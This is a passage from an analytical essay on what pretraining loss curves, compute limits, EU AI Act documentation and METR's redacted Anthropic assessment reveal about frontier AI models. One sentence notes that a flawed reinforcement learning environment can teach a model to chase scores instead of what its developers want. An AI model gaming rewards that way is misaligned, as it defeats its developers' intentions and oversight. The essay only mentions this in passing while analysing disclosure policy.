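| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
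| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales. The capability scores are closer to comparable, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

### Equal losses, different capabilities

The losses are more informative alongside the capability scores. From GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's score rose by 15.5 points with no visible change in loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so OpenAI probably started from the same base model, or a very similar one, and got the improvement from post-training. The three Claude Sonnet models follow the same pattern, with a gain of 10.5 points at a constant loss.

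The evidence for a shared base model is stronger for Claude than for OpenAI. The three Claude releases have identical losses to the third decimal place, as we'd expect if Anthropic had measured one base model and used the result for all three. OpenAI's losses barely changed for years, so two separately trained models could easily have similar losses. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by less than 0.01, even though they use different tokenizers and so can't share a base model without substantial changes.

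Equal losses are still better evidence of a shared base model than matching dates, which outsiders had to use before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic partly redacted, drew on scores for unnamed internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of these models had the same dates as public ones in METR's chart, and inferred that each pair came from one pretrained model. But dates can mislead. Anthropic's loss chart includes an internal model from August 2026, the same month as Fable 5.1, but their losses are 0.238 and 0.248, so they probably had different bases.

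The August model's loss is much closer to that of Fable 5.2, which scores 3.6 points higher. Anthropic may have given the August model more post-training and released it as Fable 5.2, or Fable 5.2 may have reached the same loss in a different way. We can't tell from the charts which happened.

A rival learns from the OpenAI figures that post-training can add 22 points to a base model like GPT-4o's, since o3 scored that much higher at almost the same loss. This helps the rival decide how to divide a budget between pretraining and post-training, but not how to do the post-training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and reward rules. A flaw in one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want.

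Loss alone is a poor guide to capability. GPT-4.5's loss is well below o3's, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed base-model loss rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. By that measure, about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result would carry over to closed models.

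### The break in OpenAI's trend

OpenAI's losses fell slowly for three years and then quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. In their fit, which leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration as roughly four to ten times.

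From February to November, the steeper line falls by about 0.12, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. Capability indexes didn't speed up nearly as much, so a rival that used the loss curve to forecast the capabilities of OpenAI's next models would probably overestimate them.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note of December 5 proposes that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures predictions one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at using many of them. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its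 reports.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation for the break itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had spare computing capacity to use on larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same terms. If gw is right, the flat part of the curve is unusually flat and the steep part is partly catching up. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 falls by 0.041 a year, and the recent rate is less than four times that.

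The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the curve's shape was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If that tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 is equivalent to 0.859 in GPT-4's units, and OpenAI's progress in 2023 and 2024 was faster than the chart suggests.

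Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Outsiders can already attempt a crude version using two compute estimates. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an online discussion, estimates about 3 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, assuming 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent utilization. If both estimates are right, the loss fell by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 with 14 times the compute. It fell by another 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If each tenfold increase in compute kept lowering the loss by the same amount, achieving that second drop through compute alone would have required several thousand times as much compute as GPT-4.5 used.

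With the 5 percent tokenizer correction, the estimate falls to about 40-fold, so it is too unreliable to quote. But OpenAI's total compute spending grew only about sevenfold over those 21 months, at the threefold annual rate that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives. Even the lower estimate therefore suggests that better data or methods, which the calculation can't identify, accounted for a good part of the increase.

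### Why the labs' losses can't be compared

In the charts, Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of GPT-6.2 Astra. This gap is mainly due to differences in the text and the tokenizer, and nobody believes that Claude 1 was far better.

OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, as it had for the chart in its GPT-4 report. Some text is easier to predict than other text, however good the model is, so the term E in the Chinchilla loss formula depends on the text, and losses measured on different text can't be compared directly. Two developers could avoid this problem by testing on the same public documents, but those may already be in one model's training data. Private code avoids that risk, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

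The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-character passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. A tokenizer that splits the passage into 250 tokens gives a loss of 0.8, and one that splits it into 200 gives 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both, so developers could fix this part fairly easily.

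Training choices can also change the loss without making the final product worse. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument mentions how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training text. Kaplan worries that developers could exploit these choices if loss became a limit, because customers don't pay for low loss and developers would therefore lose almost nothing by making it look worse. The same choices could distort a comparison even if every developer were honest.

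Percentage changes in loss are somewhat safer to compare than levels, because a tokenizer that makes every loss 25 percent higher doesn't change them. Anthropic's loss fell 10 percent in the seven months from Claude Mythos Preview in April (0.250) to its internal model in November. At METR's fitted rate, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell about 11 percent in the same period. This suggests only loosely that the two companies' pretraining improved at a similar pace in 2026, since the unpredictable part of each test text is unknown and one endpoint is a model Anthropic hasn't released.

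The choice of text may matter less for trends. Ivanov got similar results whether the losses came from code, web text or miscellaneous pretraining data. Mowshowitz also thinks the trend within one model family is the most useful thing to watch at first.

### Under 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic also disclosed, through its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. He wrote that people had typically overestimated the compute. The 10^26 FLOP limit includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

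The number is the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use to define frontier models, 10^26 FLOP. So Anthropic disclosed which side of a legal threshold most of its models fall on, without giving a figure for any of them. The equations in earlier sections need an exact value for compute. With only a limit, they give the largest possible model size for each assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. The disclosure also covers only "most" models, and McCandlish didn't name any exceptions.

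Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of the BF16 peak, or $140 million at $2 an hour. If Anthropic trained entirely in FP8 at the same utilization, the hours and the cost would both be half as large. The chips and time assumed for GPT-4.5 would give 6 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8 instead of 3 × 10^26 in BF16.

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. According to a note on the blog of Willison (2025), the company told the author of an article that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, $30 million pays for 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The loss chart makes the cost harder to interpret, because if Claude 3.7 Sonnet shares a base model with its two predecessors, the figure could cover that base or only the training Anthropic added for the new release.

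### One estimate and its revision

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commentator who had published detailed guesses about Claude's size, revised his guess about the Opus 4 line of large Claude models in a December 5 reply to backslashN. He thought Anthropic's limit probably covered several of these models, though Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 could have used more compute. The token counts and compute below follow from his other figures.

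| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute, from C = 6rN² | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60 to 70% | perhaps 40% |

Both versions are consistent. For the earlier one, 6 × 120 × (650 billion)² is 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure Nesov had given. The revised one comes to about a quarter of that, safely below Anthropic's limit. The chip counts are also consistent, since at 40 percent utilization the earlier run would have taken 89 days and the revised one 85. The revised run needs half as many chips for a quarter of the compute because an H100 runs BF16 at half the speed of FP8.

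Nesov changed his assumption about serving utilization because of Claude's prices. As with the price-based size estimates for GPT-4o, a smaller model should cost less to run. If he had kept 120 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute would have meant a model half the size. But Claude's prices had not changed, so Anthropic would have been earning a much larger profit on each token than he thought likely. For a reasonable margin, he would have had to assume that Anthropic's chips ran at only about 30 percent utilization when serving users. He compromised on a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter and 40 percent utilization.

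The cost of generating a token is roughly proportional to active parameters divided by utilization. That ratio is 1,000 billion for the earlier guess (650 billion divided by 0.65), 1,125 billion for the revised one, and 1,083 billion for a 325-billion-parameter model at 30 percent utilization. These values are so close that an outsider who sees only the price could hardly tell the three apart.

Many other combinations fit too. The next table shows the largest model that 10^26 FLOP allows at different ratios, and the serving utilization that would keep the cost per token at the level of Nesov's earlier guess.

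| Tokens per active parameter | Largest active size | Training tokens | Serving utilization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 91% |
| 60 | 527 billion | 32 trillion | 53% |
| 120 | 373 billion | 45 trillion | 37% |
| 400 | 204 billion | 82 trillion | 20% |

No large service runs at 91 percent utilization, so the prices rule out the largest model in the table if Nesov's view of the margin is right, but they aren't enough to choose among the rest. Nesov could even have kept all 650 billion parameters and lowered the ratio to 39.

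Memorization tests offer a partial check on these model sizes. Nesov assumed eight total parameters for each active one, which gives 5.2 trillion in total before the revision and 3.6 trillion after. Li estimated 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 from its knowledge of obscure facts, with a range of about 500 billion to 5.1 trillion. Nesov's revised figure is within that range, and the earlier one is just above it. With the same eight-to-one split, Li's central estimate gives 200 billion active parameters and about 300 training tokens per active parameter for a run of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That ratio would be ordinary for a mixture-of-experts model, but the model would be less than half the size Nesov estimated.

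A single ratio of tokens to parameters may not describe these models. Nesov thinks the loss charts show that both companies keep pretraining existing models, and that only some of the intermediate versions are near the compute-optimal point. He guesses, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining. If so, each release would have a higher ratio than the one before, and an outsider using N = √(C/6r) would need to know which version a compute figure referred to.

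The revision also changed Nesov's forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. He had expected a run of that generation to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8 and now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 in BF16, again a fourfold reduction. He revised his estimates of size, data, hardware, serving and future compute because of one sentence about models already on sale, which shows how heavily the estimates depend on each other. No figure for the future run has been published, and Anthropic has confirmed none of his estimates.

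### From company spending to one training run

Company accounts give much larger numbers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), the filing reported $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

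These totals only loosely limit the size of a training run. If two-thirds of the first-half bill went to research and development, that $5.9 billion would pay for 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization. That is enough for 42 runs at the upper limit Anthropic gave for most of its models. Both the two-thirds share and the price are guesses, and the price is uncertain because Anthropic also uses Google's chips. The totals set a tighter limit when the company was smaller. By the same arithmetic, its whole 2023 budget would have bought about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

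The rest of the research budget pays for work other than the final training runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) says research compute is used to test researchers' ideas, most of which never become products. Anthropic also uses it for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's spending in 2024 followed the same pattern. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on serving users, and most of the research compute probably went to experiments or unreleased models. The assumed GPT-4.5 run of 100,000 H100s for three months would have cost about $440 million at $2 per GPU-hour, or 9 percent of the research total.

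A company's spending growth is no more reliable for estimating the size of a single training run. Suppose an outsider took Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost as $30 million in early 2025 and assumed that the cost of a run grew fourfold a year, along with the company's spending. By August 2026 a run would cost $240 million and use 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the limit that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. An outsider could easily make the same mistake with OpenAI, whose compute spending Brockman expected to triple to $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

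Outsiders could learn far more from a breakdown of spending than from another total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, as one of three measures. If a company reported the share used for its largest training run separately from its experiments, an outsider could multiply that share by the spending in its accounts to estimate the run's cost. A 2 percent share of $5.9 billion would be $118 million, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the same assumed price and utilization.

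## The EU AI Act: who receives which figures

Outsiders studying a closed model usually lack most of the inputs to the equations. The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, request nearly all of them from developers: parameter count, token count, training compute, hardware time and energy use. National authorities, companies that build on the model and the public get rougher versions of these figures or none. Whether this protects a developer's secrets depends on what each group can calculate from the figures it receives.

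### Three versions of the same figures

Developers that follow the EU's July 2025 code of practice record their figures in its *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who receives each figure and its minimum precision. The table applies those rules to DeepSeek-V3's published pretraining figures as an illustration. The last row assumes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and uses the form's example of a benchmark task, generating 100,000 tokens.

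| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 670 billion | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10 trillion | not given |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | not given |
| Training time | 50 days; 100,000 H800-days | 1 to 3 months | not given |
| Training energy | two significant figures | two significant figures | not given |
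| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP | not given |

Developers must give companies building on the model their version of the documentation without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only on request, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

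The form also has written sections, including about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key design choices. Both go to the AI Office and national authorities. The sample answer names the optimizer and the number of passes over the data, so these sections are closer to a training recipe than any of the totals, though they are too short to list the full settings of a large run.

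Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep this information confidential. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duty covers trade secrets and other business information as well as public safety and security. Developers that don't follow the code must show in some other way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

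### Calculations the AI Office can make

The form has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office can calculate their number. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by 6 and by 15 trillion tokens gives 36.7 billion, which is within 1 percent of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion even though both inputs are rounded to two significant figures.

Utilization is harder to calculate because developers need to report hardware time to only one significant figure. An entry of 100,000 H800-days could mean anything from 95,000 to 150,000. Combined with the compute figure and the BF16 peak, that range puts utilization between 26 and 41 percent, which is hardly more precise than the usual assumption of 30 to 50 percent. Rounding hides less when the first digit is higher. An entry of 900,000 days covers only 850,000 to 950,000, so the AI Office could calculate utilization to within about 6 percent.

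The accuracy of the compute figure limits the accuracy of these calculations. The European Commission lets developers use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. If a developer reports 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the form's example, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25, so the second digit gives very little information.

The result also depends on what counts as training compute. The Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward this threshold, including for samples they discarded. They can leave out failed experiments, reward models and calculations repeated to save memory. If synthetic data took a large share of the compute, dividing the total by 6D would overestimate the number of active parameters.

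Regulators can also combine figures to catch mistakes and false reports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests comparing a developer's hardware-based compute estimate with one based on parameters and a third based on energy use. The study would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that understated its compute threefold might therefore go undetected. One that falsified all its figures consistently would pass any such test, because the developer supplies every input. Records from cloud companies would be a more independent check, but the study notes that about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe.

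This kind of check casts doubt on an example in the Commission's own guidelines, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Assuming 50 percent utilization, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 and by 1 billion parameters gives 108 trillion training tokens, more than three times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion. The assumed utilization was probably much too high, or the hours included other work.

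### Training-content summaries

The public gets a separate document, a summary of the model's training content. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to publish it by the time they put a new model on the EU market. For models released earlier, they have until August 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Developers measure the data after filtering and before training, and they can leave out datasets that keep changing. They don't have to disclose the exact mixture.

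xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the model in the top band for all four types of data. That means more than 10 trillion text tokens, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. In the field for large public datasets, xAI wrote only that its main source was publicly available material from the internet. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it listed categories such as research repositories and community sites.

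Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries published by January 12, 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the Dublin research group AIAL, listed 80. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have each published at least one. AIAL couldn't find summaries for 46 models that it believes need one, including gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.6.

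A complete summary could reveal more than its size band. The template defines a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type used in training, and developers must name every large one. If a developer named a text dataset known to contain 300 billion tokens, all the public text used in training would have to total less than 10 trillion tokens, because 300 billion is 3 percent of 10 trillion. Developers must also list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, so a list of 200,000 domains would mean the developer had scraped about 2 million.

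In practice, the answers are too vague for either calculation. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without saying which version or how much of it OpenAI used. In August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it scraped.

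### Combining two bounds

A size band can still limit a model's size when someone combines it with a limit on compute. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its text above 10 trillion tokens. Anthropic has also said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Opus 5 is one of them and Anthropic used all the text at least once, then

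active parameters < 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10 trillion) = 1.67 trillion

This rules out very little. Even the larger of Nesov's two guesses for the Opus 4 line, 650 billion, was far below the limit. But narrower bands would quickly make the result more useful, as these invented examples show:

| Text tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 trillion | Less than 10^26 | Less than 1.67 trillion |
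| More than 10 trillion | Less than 5 × 10^25 | Less than 833 billion |
| 30 to 40 trillion | Less than 10^26 | Less than 556 billion |
| 30 to 40 trillion | 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 208 to 556 billion |
| 35 trillion | 8 × 10^25 | 381 billion |

The upper limit on parameters comes from the highest possible compute and the lowest possible token count. A lower limit requires the lowest possible compute and the highest possible token count, so only the last two rows have one.

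The upper limit still holds if some of the compute went to repeated text, images or reinforcement learning, because that leaves less for a single pass over the text and makes the largest possible model smaller. The limit would be too low if some of the text went unused. If Anthropic prepared 10 trillion tokens and trained on only half of them, the limit would double to 3.33 trillion parameters. It could also fail if Opus 5 was built on an earlier model and the two figures covered different parts of the training.

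The middle band can help set an upper bound on a model's training compute. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) puts Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 in that band, so its text is at most 10 trillion tokens. If a leak showed that a model in this band had 100 billion active parameters, one pass over the text would take at most 6 × 10^24 FLOP. To exceed the Act's 10^25 threshold, the developer would have had to repeat the text or use a lot of compute on something else.

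### How well the safeguards work

The version for national authorities is the weakest point. It gives DeepSeek-V3's size only as a band and its training compute only as a power of ten, but it gives the compute for generating text to two significant figures. Dividing 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP by 100,000 tokens and by 2 gives 37 billion active parameters. The rounded count of training tokens covers 9.5 trillion to 15 trillion, so training compute, estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, is between 2.1 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The authorities can therefore calculate training compute to within a factor of 1.6, although they were supposed to know it only to within a factor of ten.

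A real entry would reveal a little less, because it would also include attention compute and a developer could choose a different benchmark task. But authorities also receive a description of the task, so they could correct for much of this. Energy use to two significant figures also gets around the rounding, because someone who knew the chip type could estimate the GPU-hours from it. Giving national authorities bands for energy and generation compute as well would fix most of the problem.

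Public size bands protect much better against reconstruction, mainly because the top one has no upper limit. They can still reveal a little over time, because developers must update a summary, normally every six months, if they train a model on enough new data. If an update moved a model from the middle band to the top one, readers would know that its training text had passed 10 trillion tokens in that period.

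Restricting who gets the figures protects them from competitors only as long as everyone who has them keeps them confidential. The spread of the GPT-4 figures shows how hard it is to recall totals once somebody leaks them. The rule that authorities can request only what they need helps by limiting how many figures an authority has to leak.

The EU rules for new models make almost no use of delayed disclosure. Erben and colleagues even recommend that developers notify the Commission of a large run shortly before it starts, when the compute plan is probably most valuable to a rival. Regulators need that information early, but the public rarely does. Publishing exact token counts two years after a release would let researchers study trends, and by then most rivals would have moved on to different models and ratios.

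### Accountability and trade secrecy

The main complaint about the public bands is that they no longer distinguish between models. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 summaries and found six in the top text band and five in the middle one. The top band included Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* argues that a rule that can't separate 12 trillion tokens from 50 trillion gives regulators little information. That is a fair criticism of the public document, but the AI Office can request the number to two significant figures.

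Most of the purposes the Commission gives for the summaries don't depend on an exact total, such as 34 trillion training tokens. A copyright holder needs to know whether a developer used a particular work. AIAL points out that naming the version of Common Crawl would help, because each version contains a known set of pages, and that naming the crawlers would let website owners block them. People concerned about privacy need to know what user data a developer collected.

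Exact figures matter more for enforcing the compute threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the 30 percent margin, so near 10^25 the AI Office needs a careful calculation and the inputs behind it. Precision hardly matters far above the threshold, since models trained with 7 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP have the same presumption of systemic risk. Exact energy figures also help in adding up consumption across many models, and researchers need token counts to measure how training is changing.

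The hardest case is language coverage. xAI says that Grok 4.5's data has "substantial representation across EU official languages", but an Estonian company can't tell from this how much Estonian text the model was trained on. A percentage for each language, given to one significant figure, would be enough. But those percentages are part of the data mixture and therefore of the training recipe, so developers have a much better argument for keeping them secret than for hiding the total.

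xAI made a broader secrecy claim when it sued to block a California law on training-data disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers all pretrain on essentially the same public data. If that is right, naming the public sources would give away little, although the filtering and proportions could still be valuable.

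A developer that objects to narrower size bands should have to show which calculation those bands would allow, much as a company claiming a combination as a trade secret must identify it. The Commission could split the top text band at 20, 40 and 80 trillion tokens without revealing much about model size, as long as compute stayed private. But a single announcement by the developer can make compute public. For a model under Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP, a band of 40 to 80 trillion tokens would mean fewer than 417 billion active parameters, a quarter of the maximum under the current band.

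## Anthropic's redactions and DeepSeek-R1: would the figures help a competitor?

Developers that withhold figures often argue that publishing them would help competitors. Information can help competitors in three ways. It can show that an idea works and is therefore worth pursuing. It can give them a target, such as a benchmark score or another company's utilization, that shows how far behind they are. Or it can explain the method.

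Anthropic made this argument in November 2026 about evidence that few people outside the company have seen. The history of DeepSeek-R1 is easier to judge because OpenAI published a result without the method, and DeepSeek soon matched it.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice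 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes.

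METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that guess is right and the pace doubled, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

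METR also wrote that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic removed. This can easily happen. Suppose METR had relied on the share of training problems that a model had written and checked by itself. Rivals would learn from the measure's name, even without a number, that Anthropic trained its models this way and thought the share worth tracking. Judge Warren made a similar point in the H-bomb case about picking the three right concepts out of many.

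### The case for and against the redactions

Of the withheld categories, details about bottlenecks would probably help a rival more than an estimate of algorithmic progress. If a rival learned that Anthropic needed a tenth as much compute each year to reach the same loss, it could compare that rate with its own and set a target, but it wouldn't know which changes had produced the savings. If it learned that Anthropic was short of good reinforcement learning tasks rather than chips, it could move money and staff before it ran into the same problem.

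According to Brinsa, who cites an Associated Press report, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This argument concerns safety as well as commercial advantage, since Anthropic has called for the industry to slow down and publishing ways to speed up would work against that. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise.

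The main argument against the redactions is that Anthropic chose them and also benefits from them. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. It also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers can't take mild criticism as approval. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That division is an aggregate figure, and Anthropic has separately proposed that developers report how they allocate compute.

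Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The more precise figure would have been almost useless to a rival, but it would have shown readers how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace, which is a threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

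The figures may also need to stay secret only briefly. Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, a month after METR's report. We don't know whether loss was among the intermediate measures it had removed.

Outsiders can still judge some of METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that public models' scores, taken alone, could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, and that internal models' scores make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the public report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

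Outsiders are much less able to judge what happens next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the question that matters most for forecasting.

### The request from the UK Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. His letter gave the company until December 4 to send it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

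Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the removed information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions together. He accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognized the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print but argued that a company could still show it to a committee in confidence. This answers White's argument well, because a parliamentary committee does not train language models. A confidential copy could leak, as the GPT-4 figures did, but the committee could reduce that risk by reading the report on Anthropic's premises or asking only for the evidence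 behind the main conclusions.

### What DeepSeek could learn from o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), charted the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the compute the model used while answering. Neither compute axis had values, so readers couldn't tell how many GPU-hours any point represented.

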